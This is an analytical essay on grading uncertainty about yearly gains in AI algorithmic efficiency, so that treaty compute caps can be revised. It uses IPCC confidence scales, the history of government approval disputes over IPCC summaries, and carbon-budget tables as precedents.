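A 95% statistical interval looks more than strong enough for "very likely", but the percentage leaves out structural uncertainty.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 70% chance that the statistical model behind the 95% interval is adequate. If the model is inadequate, the team gives the interval a 50% chance of containing the true value. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 82%, which is only "likely". To reach 90%, the team would have to be about 89% sure of the model.

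Few researchers could claim that for *g*. In the 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Ho's 2026 guess of a tenfold gain a year implies a halving time of 3.6 months, which is below that interval. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the guess also covers post-training and newer models, which the preprint omitted. But a team that uses a study of past models to set a future cap must allow for such omissions.

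Working Group I made a similar allowance in the IPCC's fifth assessment. It called the 5–95% range of its climate models' temperature projections only "likely", to account for uncertainties that the models did not cover. A technical body could treat a 95% interval for *g* the same way, but it should explain the downgrade so that readers do not discount the finding again.

### Grades for *g* under a treaty

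All the evidence on *g* comes from a period in which developers could publish freely and train ever larger models. Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, training runs would stop growing and governments would restrict research into better methods. Both changes should lower *g*.

Some of the largest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* combined three improvements that work at any scale and found a gain of about 3.5 times in a small model. It contrasts this with documented gains of 10 to 50 times or more from advances that depend on scale, which only developers with enough compute can use. A cap on training compute would prevent developers from using some of these advances. But a run of 10^24 FLOP is still very large, so they could keep many of the gains already made.

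Following the IPCC guidance on conditional findings, a technical body would grade the effect of the treaty and its enforcement separately:

- If governments hold training runs at or below 10^24 FLOP and enforce the limits on research, *g* will be lower than it is now (medium confidence).
- There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether governments could enforce the limits on research.

A single grade would hide how much the probability depends on enforcement. Suppose the probability that *g* stays below 3 is 80% if enforcement works and 20% if it fails, and that success and failure of enforcement are equally probable. The overall probability is then 50%. A delegate who saw only "*g* is likely to stay below 3 under the treaty" might not notice that the finding assumed successful enforcement.

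The same method suits the risk that AI speeds up research on algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that much of this research is ordinary engineering, which AI systems may be able to automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. A team could be fairly confident that full automation would raise *g* but unsure whether full automation would happen under a treaty. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend grading the cause and the effect separately, particularly when an uncertain cause would almost certainly have severe consequences.

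### Making a grade traceable

The illustrative grades depend on choices that another team could dispute, such as rating the evidence for a *g* above 2 as medium. The IPCC has the same problem. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) says that authors often base confidence statements on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. Its co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance.

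Their remedy is to base confidence ratings on systematic reviews, with interim steps for topics that nobody has reviewed in this way. Klaas Miersch had already set out the approach with another colleague. Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, borrow from GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence, and test their version with IPCC authors. It has four steps, which a technical body could apply to *g* as follows:

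1. **Define the question.** For example, by what factor did the least training compute needed to reach a stated score on a stated set of tests fall between January and December? The definition would say whether post-training and distilled models count.
2. **Summarise the evidence in a structured way.** A table would list every study found by a published search, with its data source, authors, period, scale of compute and omissions. Readers could then see which studies share data.
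3. **Assess the certainty.** The team would rate evidence and agreement, choose a criterion from A to F and record each reason for raising or lowering the grade.
4. **Write a traceable account.** For a *g* above 2, it would explain why the team gave the observational studies more weight than the small experiments, and what result would change its mind.

Miersch and colleagues designed their framework for studies of climate policies that governments have already tried. It fits research on *g* less well, because the studies are few and measure different things. A systematic review could not average them into one reliable number, but it would make the disagreements easier to find.

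Some judgment would remain, so the technical body should collect it by formal elicitation. Each expert would first privately write down a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for *g* and the evidence for them. The group would then discuss the largest differences, and members would have time to revise their answers. If the body published both rounds, readers could see how far the experts had converged and whether they gave reasons for moving. Ho's and Scher's forecasts did not come from such a procedure. Scher wrote that his own analysis left him with a forecast "considerably higher than I initially thought", so a single new study can change an expert's forecast considerably.

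### Existing international assessments of AI

The two main international assessments of AI do not appear to use a calibrated scale. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. An IPCC team would try to estimate the probability of each path, or explain why it could not.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, explains in the foreword that the 2026 edition uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes. The writers must also acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views, according to the principles summarised on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. For example, the report cautions that expert opinions vary widely on the chance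 that humans lose control of AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, an earlier international report projected that by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. The summary gives no probability for that range, so readers cannot tell whether 20 was a reasonable upper limit or an extreme case.

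The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" that none of the panel's 40 members has to endorse on every point. It also gives examples of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and the effectiveness of governance, but not algorithmic efficiency. This category is similar to the IPCC's "limited evidence", but the report does not rate evidence and agreement separately. Elsewhere it describes the improvement of AI capabilities as "potentially accelerating", a phrase that could cover almost any probability.

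Neither group explains in describing its methods why it does without calibrated terms. Lack of time may be part of the UN panel's reason, since it first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. Neither text goes through line-by-line approval. Bengio's writers have full discretion over their content, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel could still adopt a scale for its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

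*AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends that people in AI safety use standard terms for probability ranges, with the IPCC's as a reasonable default. It also recommends putting the number beside the word, the format that readers in the experiments understood better.

### Whether a coarse grade adds anything to a distribution

A critic could object that a published distribution for *g* already contains everything a reader needs, and that five levels of confidence are too coarse to improve on it. The objection is mostly right about likelihood terms, because "likely" discards information that percentiles preserve. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer the full distribution when authors have enough information to justify one.

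The argument is less convincing for confidence. A curve centred on 10 looks the same whether it summarises fifty good measurements or one expert's opinion. The critic could reply that weak evidence should widen the curve, and it often does, but a wide curve can also describe a well-measured quantity that varies from year to year. Governments would want to distinguish the two cases, because more research would narrow a curve that is wide from weak evidence but might not narrow one that is wide from natural variation.

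Averaging forecasts into a single curve can also hide disagreement. Ho's forecast gives a 10% probability that *g* exceeds 50, while Scher's implies about 31%, and this is the outcome that matters most to a government worried that a cap is too loose. Printing both curves would show the disagreement much more clearly than the label "medium confidence" does.

The grade is most useful when nobody can defend a probability distribution. A technical body could easily draw a curve for next year's *g*, but delegates might mistake it for a measurement. If the body instead reported "limited evidence and low agreement", delegates would know that it does not yet have a measurement.

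## How governments negotiate the terms during approval

Governments can change a confidence or likelihood term after the scientists have chosen it. They must agree on every sentence of an IPCC Summary for Policymakers before publication, and some of their longest arguments have been about one word, such as the "very" in "very likely". The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts their report, but they have much less power to stop governments from removing a term or a whole sentence.

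### The approval procedure

Governments approve the outline of each report and comment on its second draft, as De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on watching IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022. The summary then goes through these steps:

1. When the full report is complete, the authors send governments a draft of the summary.
2. Governments reply with written comments, which often show the authors which phrases will cause trouble.
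3. The authors revise the draft. Governments may receive the new version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.
4. In a plenary session lasting about a week, delegates go through the text on a large screen, sentence by sentence. The authors explain the evidence and propose new wording when delegates object.
5. If a few delegations are still unsatisfied, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle". For a wider dispute, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Either group brings its wording back to the plenary.
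6. The plenary approves a sentence when nobody objects any longer. If agreement proves impossible, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence.
7. Governments accept the full report without discussing it line by line. According to a fact sheet from the IPCC, authors may then alter the chapters where necessary to make them consistent with the summary.

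Any new wording must agree with the underlying report, and the authors judge whether it does. During a session in Paris in 2007, Gabriele Hegerl, one of the authors, said that scientists could object to any rephrasing that the chapters did not support (*Science by Committee*, Scientific American, 2007). De Pryck describes this power as strong in practice, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. But the authors are under pressure to compromise. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, and agreed to keep one only after the authors threatened to resign.

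Consensus here means that no delegate present objects, but many governments send few delegates. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes counted the delegates at five sessions that approved the IPCC's synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 were represented by a single delegate, who could not follow two contact groups at once. In the sessions for the three main summaries of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions.

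### How much the text changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Each summary grew by between 17% and 53% after governments received the draft.

The researchers also catalogued every change to one of them, Working Group II's summary for the fifth assessment. Of its 886 revisions, the authors made 598 before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it. The researchers assigned each revision up to two of eleven purposes. The most common were clarity and scientific rigour before the plenary, and policy relevance and the addition of examples or concepts during it.

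The category closest to the IPCC's grades is "degree of qualification". It made up 34 of the 576 purposes assigned to plenary revisions, or about 6%. Because most revisions had two purposes, those 34 represent about 12% of the 288 revisions. The count does not separate changes that weakened a finding from those that strengthened it.

Three of the study's four authors had edited the report whose summary they catalogued. Mach assigned the purposes, and a colleague checked them. They knew what reasons delegates had given for each change but were less able to tell whether those were the real reasons, since a delegate who wants to weaken a finding can say the change is for "clarity".

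Authors and governments removed 12 words from the chosen summary for every 100 they added, one of the lower rates among the eight summaries. The rate was lowest, at 7, for the summary approved in Paris in February 2007 and highest, at 47, for the one approved in Brussels two months later. Both sessions involved disputes over graded findings.

### Madrid, 1995

The second assessment's best-known sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." The IPCC had no common scales yet, so "discernible" had no defined probability. Governments approved the summary containing this sentence in Madrid in 1995, at a session where Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to the text.

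Hughes recounts that in one of these disputes, the Saudi delegation missed a huddle in which other delegates and the authors agreed on new wording, then objected when the wording came back to the plenary. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. The head of the delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, told him that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

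Governments dislike being named in a footnote and usually ask to have their reservations recorded in the minutes instead. The threat of a footnote therefore gives the chair some power over a government that objects alone.

### Paris, February 2007

Working Group I's draft for the fourth assessment said that the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed rise in global temperature, up from "likely" in the third assessment.

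China and Saudi Arabia proposed going back to "likely", or writing "increasingly very likely". Fourteen governments and the authors opposed them, according to *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The American delegation urged the others not to redo the scientists' assessment. Susan Solomon, who was chairing, pointed out that a footnote could record a single country's disagreement.

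The phrase "very likely" stayed in the text. In return, China, which had asked for a reference to uncertainty in the models, got a footnote stating that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies". Any scientific estimate is based on current methodologies, so the footnote was a very small concession.

The authors lost another finding at the same session. The draft said the warming influence of human activity was likely at least five times that of changes in the sun. The best estimates were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about 13, and Japan asked why the text did not use ten. The authors explained they had chosen five to allow for errors in both numbers. China and Saudi Arabia argued that the two levels of confidence could not be compared and wanted the sentence removed. A contact group failed to agree, and late on the last night Solomon proposed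 deleting it.

The authors had already reduced the ratio to a figure they could defend, but it was still removed. A cautious estimate helps when a government objects that a number is too high, but not when it wants no number at all.

### Brussels, April 2007

Working Group II's draft began by assigning very high confidence (at least 9 in 10 on the numerical scale then in use) to the finding that many natural systems "are being affected by regional climate changes, particularly temperature increases". China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to lower this to "high confidence" (about 8 in 10).

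The authors defended the grade by arguing that several independent lines of evidence each deserved high confidence and all pointed the same way, so the combination deserved more. Suppose two lines each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. A technical body could make the same argument about the annual efficiency factor *g*, but the argument would be weaker because many of the studies share data.

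China replied that scientists in its own delegation disagreed. The authors asked to record a formal protest, and said that if governments removed the "very", a footnote should state that the authors did not agree. On the final morning, after an all-night session, the United States suggested dropping the confidence level altogether. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007) records that the approved text had neither a confidence level nor a footnote.

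Governments removed the authors' "very high confidence" rating of the evidence, but the effect on readers is hard to judge. The final sentence begins "Observational evidence from all continents and most oceans shows", and someone who had not heard of the dispute could take it for a plain statement of fact, which is stronger than "very high confidence".

A second finding concerned the human contribution to these effects. DeSmog, a website that follows the politics of climate change, hosts a comparison of the draft and final texts:

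- **Draft:** human-caused warming since the 1970s "has had a discernible influence" on many physical and biological systems, with high confidence
- **Final:** a global assessment of data since 1970 "has shown it is likely" that human-caused warming has had such an influence

The change replaced a probability of about 8 in 10 with any probability above 66%. It also moved the finding from the confidence scale to the likelihood scale, which makes the loss harder to notice. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names no government that asked for the change, and it describes an author presenting the evidence for the "likely" version. The authors may therefore have made the change themselves, in response to written comments or because they thought the new wording was more accurate.

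Other changes in Brussels had good scientific reasons. The draft gave very high confidence to a finding about marine and freshwater life, but China pointed out that two of the finding's three examples had only high confidence. Australia advised caution, and the plenary lowered the grade to "high". India objected to a statement that Himalayan glaciers would disappear, and the United States noticed an apparent inconsistency about the date in the underlying report. The plenary changed the wording to "recede" and removed the confidence level. The mistaken date of 2035 stayed in the chapter, but the government review kept the claim out of the summary.

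Delegates have little room to bargain over a number that comes from a documented count. In one case, the authors had found that more than 90% of about 29,000 series of observations were consistent with warming. China questioned the figure, the authors explained how they had selected the data, and delegates settled on "more than 89%".

### The online session of 2021

Governments also ask for stronger wording. In 2021 they approved Working Group I's summary for the sixth assessment in a two-week online session. The draft stated that "human influence has warmed the climate system", with no grade, because the authors considered it a fact.

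Luxembourg, supported by several European and Caribbean countries, wanted the text to say that human influence had "unequivocally" caused the observed warming. Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The compromise wording was that human influence "has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *54th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-54)* (2021) explains that delegates named these three parts because the link to human influence was unequivocal for each. India still thought the level of confidence differed among them, and Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally". Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the session, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia then accepted the sentence with a small editorial change.

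The final sentence is more certain than the draft but covers less. Whether the governments in favour of strong language appear to have won may therefore depend on whether a reader looks only at the strength of the wording or only at the scope.

Delegates at the same session disagreed about the scales themselves. The text described the chance of passing certain levels of warming as "more than a 50% likelihood", and Saint Kitts and Nevis asked for an official IPCC term instead. The authors replied that the phrase meant the same as "more likely than not", and that several governments had requested the number because policymakers would find it clearer. The governments' reason fits the experiments in which readers understood numbers better than words.

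Saudi Arabia also questioned why the summary included a low-confidence finding on tropical cyclones. Masson-Delmotte answered that the IPCC had reported such findings before when they might matter for policy, and the sentence stayed. A technical body that had to report a poorly supported estimate of *g* could cite this precedent.

### Ways to alter a graded finding

The disputes show several ways in which a finding can change between the draft and the approved text:

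| Change | Draft | Approved text | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the grade | Warming has affected marine and freshwater life (very high confidence) | The same finding (high confidence) | Brussels, 2007 |
| Remove the grade | Climate change is affecting many natural systems (very high confidence) | Similar finding with no grade | Brussels, 2007 |
| Change the scale | Human-caused warming has had a discernible influence on these systems (high confidence) | It is likely that it has | Brussels, 2007 |
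| Narrow the claim | Human influence has warmed the climate system | It has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Online, 2021 |
| Widen a range | Ice sheets partly melt with warming above 1–2°C (medium confidence) | They partly melt with warming of 1–4°C (medium confidence) | Brussels, 2007 |
| Add a caveat | Human activity very likely caused most of the warming | The same finding with a footnote on methods | Paris, 2007 |
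| Delete the finding | Human influence is likely at least five times that of the sun | Nothing | Paris, 2007 |

A lower grade is the easiest change for readers to understand, because the old and new terms are on the same scale. Removing the grade can be more confusing. In more than a dozen places, the draft for Brussels called an effect "likely", "very likely" or "virtually certain", but the final text calls it only "projected" or "expected", which are not on the IPCC's scales. A projection is a model's output under stated assumptions, and without a grade readers cannot tell how far to trust it.

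Narrowing a claim can make it more accurate, and sometimes lets authors raise the grade. In the Brussels draft, extreme rainfall was "likely to increase in frequency and intensity". The final text omitted intensity and described heavy rainfall as "very likely" to increase in frequency. In the same session, a statement about the extinction risk for 20–30% of species was limited to 20–30% of the species "assessed so far", and "high risk" became "increased risk". Both versions of that statement kept the grade "likely", so comparing only the grades would not reveal the change.

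Widening a range works in a similar way. The finding on ice sheets kept its medium confidence, but the warming at which melting would occur became much less certain. Governments could widen the range for *g* from "between 2 and 50" to "between 1 and 200" without changing its confidence level, but the new range would be of little use in deciding how far to lower a cap.

Deletion is the only change that leaves nothing in the summary for a reader to question. A footnote at least shows that somebody disagreed.

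### Is approval a form of political bargaining?

John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I for its early assessments, wrote in 2007 that governments had made no changes to the summaries for political or ideological reasons. De Pryck quotes this as an example of how the IPCC's leaders long described the process, and argues that social scientists have since shown that it is more political.

Mach and colleagues defend a weaker version of Houghton's view. They find that most revisions improve clarity, rigour or usefulness, and that sensitive passages usually get longer. A passage in the 2013 summary on the apparent slowdown in warming, for example, grew from 54 words to 128. But they accept that governments have cut important material when tensions were high, which may have distorted the summaries. In 2014 governments cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed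 three figures showing emissions by region or income group.

Hughes sees the sessions as a continuation of the UN climate negotiations. Many delegates take part in both, and they try to remove wording that could be used against their governments later. The emissions figures are her main example. Grouping countries by income would have put pressure on fast-growing economies to accept obligations that earlier agreements had placed only on developed countries. Governments that opposed the income groups said openly that they worried about how negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. The contact group met over three days without reaching agreement.

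The two sides could both be right about the material they studied. Mach and colleagues counted all the revisions in one summary, most of which were routine. Hughes and De Pryck drew on interviews, observation and the best-documented disputes, which concern sentences that are more political than average. Neither side counted how often grades went up or down, so the overall effect of approval on the IPCC's grades is unknown.

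Houghton's claim is too strong. In Brussels the authors restated their confidence level, explained it twice and protested formally, and governments still removed it. The 2014 deletions had an openly political motive. But none of these disputes led to an approved sentence that contradicted the underlying report, and the grades that changed moved by about one step. The scientific content of the approved sentences seems mostly safe, and the greater risk is that governments leave out findings that matter to them.

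The outcome also depends on circumstances unrelated to the evidence. In both Paris and Brussels, China and Saudi Arabia objected to the word "very" in a statement, and many governments and the authors opposed them. They failed in Paris but partly succeeded in Brussels. One likely reason is that the Brussels delegates did not reach the last two sections until 10 p.m. on the final day, when deleting text was the quickest way to finish.

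### What would carry over to a binding number

An IPCC summary does not oblige any government to act. After the IPCC approved its report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States placed a statement in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. A government that approved a revised compute cap could not avoid the consequences with such a statement, because its own developers would have to obey the new limit. It would therefore have more reason to contest the estimate of *g* beforehand. Governments strongly resist even findings that might only influence a future treaty, as they did in the dispute over income groups and in a similar dispute in 2013 over the carbon budget, a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions.

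An objecting government would face less pressure from other governments under MIRI's draft agreement than in Madrid and Paris, where objectors gave way partly because they were so few. Only the United States and China would decide at first, and each could veto a change. If one of them rejected an estimate, it would not face a group of fourteen, and a footnote naming it as the objector would not remove its veto.

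Deleting an estimate of *g* would also have different consequences from deleting a disputed sentence in an IPCC summary. The IPCC can publish the summary without the sentence, and readers lose one finding among many. But governments need some estimate of *g* to revise a cap, so without one the old cap would probably stay in force.

IPCC authors' right to refuse wording would carry over only partly. It works because they can point to a long report based on published research. The literature on *g* is small, and some evidence about secret projects would come from intelligence reports that the technical body could not show to every delegate. Its scientists could defend a figure that anyone can recalculate, as the IPCC authors did with the 29,000 series of observations. They would have more trouble defending a range based on their own judgment, and most current estimates of *g* rely heavily on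 judgment.

The round of written comments would be the easiest part of the IPCC process to transfer. It produced two-thirds of the revisions in the summary that Mach and colleagues catalogued, and delegates did not need to meet. A technical body could collect comments on a short text every few months, but a week of line-by-line approval would be impractical that often. The body could also publish its own graded estimate before governments began to negotiate. Governments could still adopt a different figure for the cap, but anyone could compare it with the published estimate.

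## A single number, a range, or a number with a stated probability

A technical body that published a graded estimate of *g* would still have to turn it into a cap, and governments would have to decide whether to write that cap as a single number, a range, or a number with the probability that it is low enough. "Low enough" can mean several things because three quantities are uncertain.

### Three uncertain quantities

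The annual efficiency factor *g* determines how far a cap must fall to keep the permitted capability constant. A 90% probability for *g* means a 90% chance that the cut at least matched the efficiency gain, but the original cap could still have been too high.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. A probability could be stated for the chance that a model trained right at a compute cap would not be dangerous. Specialists in algorithmic efficiency could not estimate it alone, because it depends on what counts as dangerous and on how a model might cause harm. There may also be no sharp compute threshold, since the same model can be harmless in most uses and dangerous in a few.

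The compute used in a particular training run is also uncertain, because developers and inspectors have to estimate it. The probability in this case is the chance that a run reported as 9 × 10^23 FLOP actually stayed below 10^24. Better inspections would raise that chance but would not narrow the estimates of *g*.

An invented example shows how much the first two probabilities can differ. Suppose experts think a dangerous model would take about 10^25 FLOP with today's algorithms, and give an 84% probability that it would take more than 10^24. Suppose also that *g* has a median of 10 and an 80% chance of lying between 2 and 50. If both quantities follow independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale and the cap stays at 10^24, the probability that a model at the cap is safe falls within a year from 84% to 50%. Cutting the cap tenfold would bring the probability back to 81%, and cutting it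 fiftyfold would raise it to 93%.

The tenfold cut has a 50% chance of offsetting the year's progress, but it leaves an 81% chance of safety because the original cap included a margin. Readers could confuse the two if a decision recorded only "50%". In the rest of this section, "probability" means the chance that a cut offsets progress, unless otherwise stated.

### From a forecast to a cap

The formula for a revised cap is

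revised cap = old cap / *g*^*t*

where *t* is the time in years over which the cut should offset progress. It assumes that *g* is the same at every scale of compute, which the experiments on transformers make doubtful.

Anson Ho's forecast for Epoch AI, for example, has a best guess of 10 and an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. Treated as a normal distribution on a base-10 logarithmic scale, it has a mean of 1, with the 10th and 90th percentiles 0.7 below and above the mean. In any normal distribution, these percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation here is about 0.55. The distribution can be used to calculate a cut for any probability governments might choose. The table starts from a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and its two-year columns assume that *g* has the same unknown value in both years.

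| Probability that the cut offsets progress | Cut after one year | Revised cap (FLOP) | Cut after two years | Revised cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (*g* = 3) | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 100 times | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 66% | 17 times | 6.0 × 10^22 | 280 times | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| 90% | 50 times | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2,500 times | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| 95% | 79 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 6,200 times | 1.6 × 10^20 |
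| 99% | 186 times | 5.4 × 10^21 | 34,500 times | 2.9 × 10^19 |

The draft agreement assumed a *g* of 3, the central estimate of the 2024 study that MIRI calls "the canonical paper" on the subject. Ho's forecast also covers post-training, and if it is right, a threefold cut has only about a 17% chance of being large enough. A government told only that "*g* is 3" would not know that, under another credible forecast, the resulting cap is very probably too loose.

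Some of the revised caps would conflict with other limits in MIRI's draft. The 50% cap equals the draft's limit on post-training, and the 99% cap is below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which anyone may train without reporting. Governments would therefore have to lower all the thresholds together. Enforcement would also become harder, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, could reach the 90% cap in about 15 days and the two-year 99% cap in about half an hour.

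The bottom rows of the table are much less reliable than the middle ones. Ho gave a median and an interval but not the shape of the curve, so the 95% and 99% cuts depend on assuming a bell curve. A curve with thicker tails (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) fits the same median and interval, but gives a cut of about 100 times for 95% and about 870 times for 99%. The 99% cap would then be almost five times lower than with the bell curve.

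### How the spread grows over time

The gap between the 50% and 99% caps is a factor of about 19 after one year and 345 after two. It grows this fast because an error in a constant rate compounds every year. If *g* instead varied independently from year to year, with the same curve for each year, high and low years would partly cancel out, and the two-year cut for 90% would be a factor of about 970 instead of 2,500. A technical body would have to decide how much of its uncertainty is ignorance of a steady rate and how much is real variation, and the published estimates are little help in deciding.

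Frequent revisions keep the spread smaller. After six months, *t* is 0.5, so the 90% cut is the square root of 50, or a factor of about 7. Governments would also have evidence from those six months when deciding on the next cut.

Governments should calculate each new cap from the original one, using the latest estimate of total progress since then. Otherwise the safety margins compound. Suppose the original cap is 10^24 FLOP, governments cut it fiftyfold in advance of the first year, and the technical body later establishes that efficiency rose tenfold. A second fiftyfold cut on top of the first would bring the cap to 4 × 10^20 FLOP. If the body instead started again from 10^24 and divided by 10 for the first year and by 50 for the second, whose progress is still unknown, the cap would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP, five times higher. A cap could even rise after a revision if earlier estimates of progress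 proved too high.

The treaty must also specify whether a cut covers past or future progress. If governments cut the cap at the end of the year to offset that year's progress, the cap will be too loose until then, by a factor that reaches *g* on the last day. Cutting in advance avoids this but relies on a forecast instead of a measurement.

### Carbon budgets by probability

The closest precedent for a limit with a stated probability is the IPCC's carbon budget. The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* defines a carbon budget as the most carbon dioxide that people can emit while limiting warming to a given level "with a given probability". The idea works because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. Lahn (2020) explains why in *Changing climate change*, a study of how the concept entered the IPCC's reports. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere a little less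 than the one before, but the oceans absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The 2021 summary contains these remaining budgets, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020:

| Temperature limit | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

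The percentages are probabilities of staying within the warming limit. For 1.5°C, the largest carbon budget is three times the smallest. Compute caps in a table with the same columns would vary much more. Under Ho's forecast, the cap after one year would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP at 17% and 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP at 83%, an 11-fold difference.

The probabilities cover only uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet and about some further feedbacks. A footnote to the table lists other sources of error, including the climate's response after emissions reach net zero, which could change a budget by 420 billion tonnes in either direction. That is more than the 83% budget for 1.5°C. Future emissions of other greenhouse gases could move the budgets by another 220 billion tonnes or more. A table of caps would need similar notes on what its probabilities exclude, such as a sudden change in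 algorithms or the use of models trained before the treaty.

### The fight over cumulative emissions

Governments first approved carbon budgets in Stockholm in September 2013, as part of Working Group I's summary for the fifth assessment. According to IISD (2013), representatives of 116 governments argued over the summary line by line for four days and nights. Cumulative emissions were among the most disputed subjects and the last that governments approved.

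China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a figure relating warming to total carbon dioxide ignored other greenhouse gases. The issue was also political, because a fixed total implies that emissions must eventually stop, that some fossil fuels must stay in the ground, and that countries must divide the remaining emissions among themselves.

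Lahn learned from interviews with some of the IPCC authors that they had expected the resistance. They had supported every sentence of the relevant chapter with many references, and colleagues outside the meeting calculated new figures whenever delegates asked for them. The talks ran into the early hours of the final day. With a press conference already scheduled, the objecting governments gave in and accepted the section with some additions. The approved text, which the climate blog HotWhopper quoted, gave budgets for 2°C at probabilities above 33%, 50% and 66%.

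A year later, IPCC authors prepared a table of budgets for the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the three working groups. The table sorted the budgets by the share of model simulations that stayed within each limit, which is not quite a probability. Some developing countries wanted a limit stricter than 2°C and asked for figures for 1.5°C. Researchers had hardly studied that limit, so the authors had to derive the figures from models designed for higher temperatures. They included these figures despite the weak evidence because they feared that these countries would otherwise oppose the whole table.

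Governments accepted the table without controversy, including a row that compared the budgets with the much larger amount of carbon in fossil fuels. This surprised some scientists, and some guessed that Saudi Arabia had not been paying attention. Another possible reason is that the hardest argument had already taken place in Stockholm, though Lahn does not test this. The carbon budget was disputed again in South Korea in October 2018, according to *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018). By 2021 the IPCC had put a table with five probabilities in the summary. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, calls the summary the most prominent place for any finding.

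### Nobody chose a column

Governments have approved these tables but have not used them to set a legal limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains temperature limits and the aim of balancing emissions with removals in the second half of the century. It contains no carbon budget and does not specify a required probability of staying within the temperature limits. Governments could therefore approve five budgets for 1.5°C without choosing among them.

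Many reports of the remaining carbon budget use the 50% figure without drawing attention to that choice. *What is left in the global carbon budget*, from the Australian ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, warns that the usual figures give only "a toss of a coin chance" of success. At the emission rates it used, the 50% budget for 1.5°C would last about 11 years and the 83% budget 6. In 2026, the key findings of IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, gave a "central estimate" of 130 billion tonnes for the remaining budget. That budget has a 50% probability of keeping warming to 1.5°C, but the sentence that gives the estimate leaves out the probability.

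A compute cap would have to use one column, because a developer must know how large a training run may be. The precedent is encouraging only in that it shows governments with opposed interests, including China and the United States, can approve a table of limits by probability. It is unknown whether they could also agree on one column, and the fight in Stockholm took place even though no column was binding.

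The choice of probability would also matter more for compute than for carbon. Raising it from 50% to 83% reduces the carbon budget for 1.5°C by 40%, while on Ho's forecast it reduces a one-year compute cap by 70%.

### A tolerance for measured compute

Uncertainty about the size of a particular training run calls for a margin of error that regulators accept. The European Commission (2025) set one for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. A provider may estimate its training compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainties. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre.

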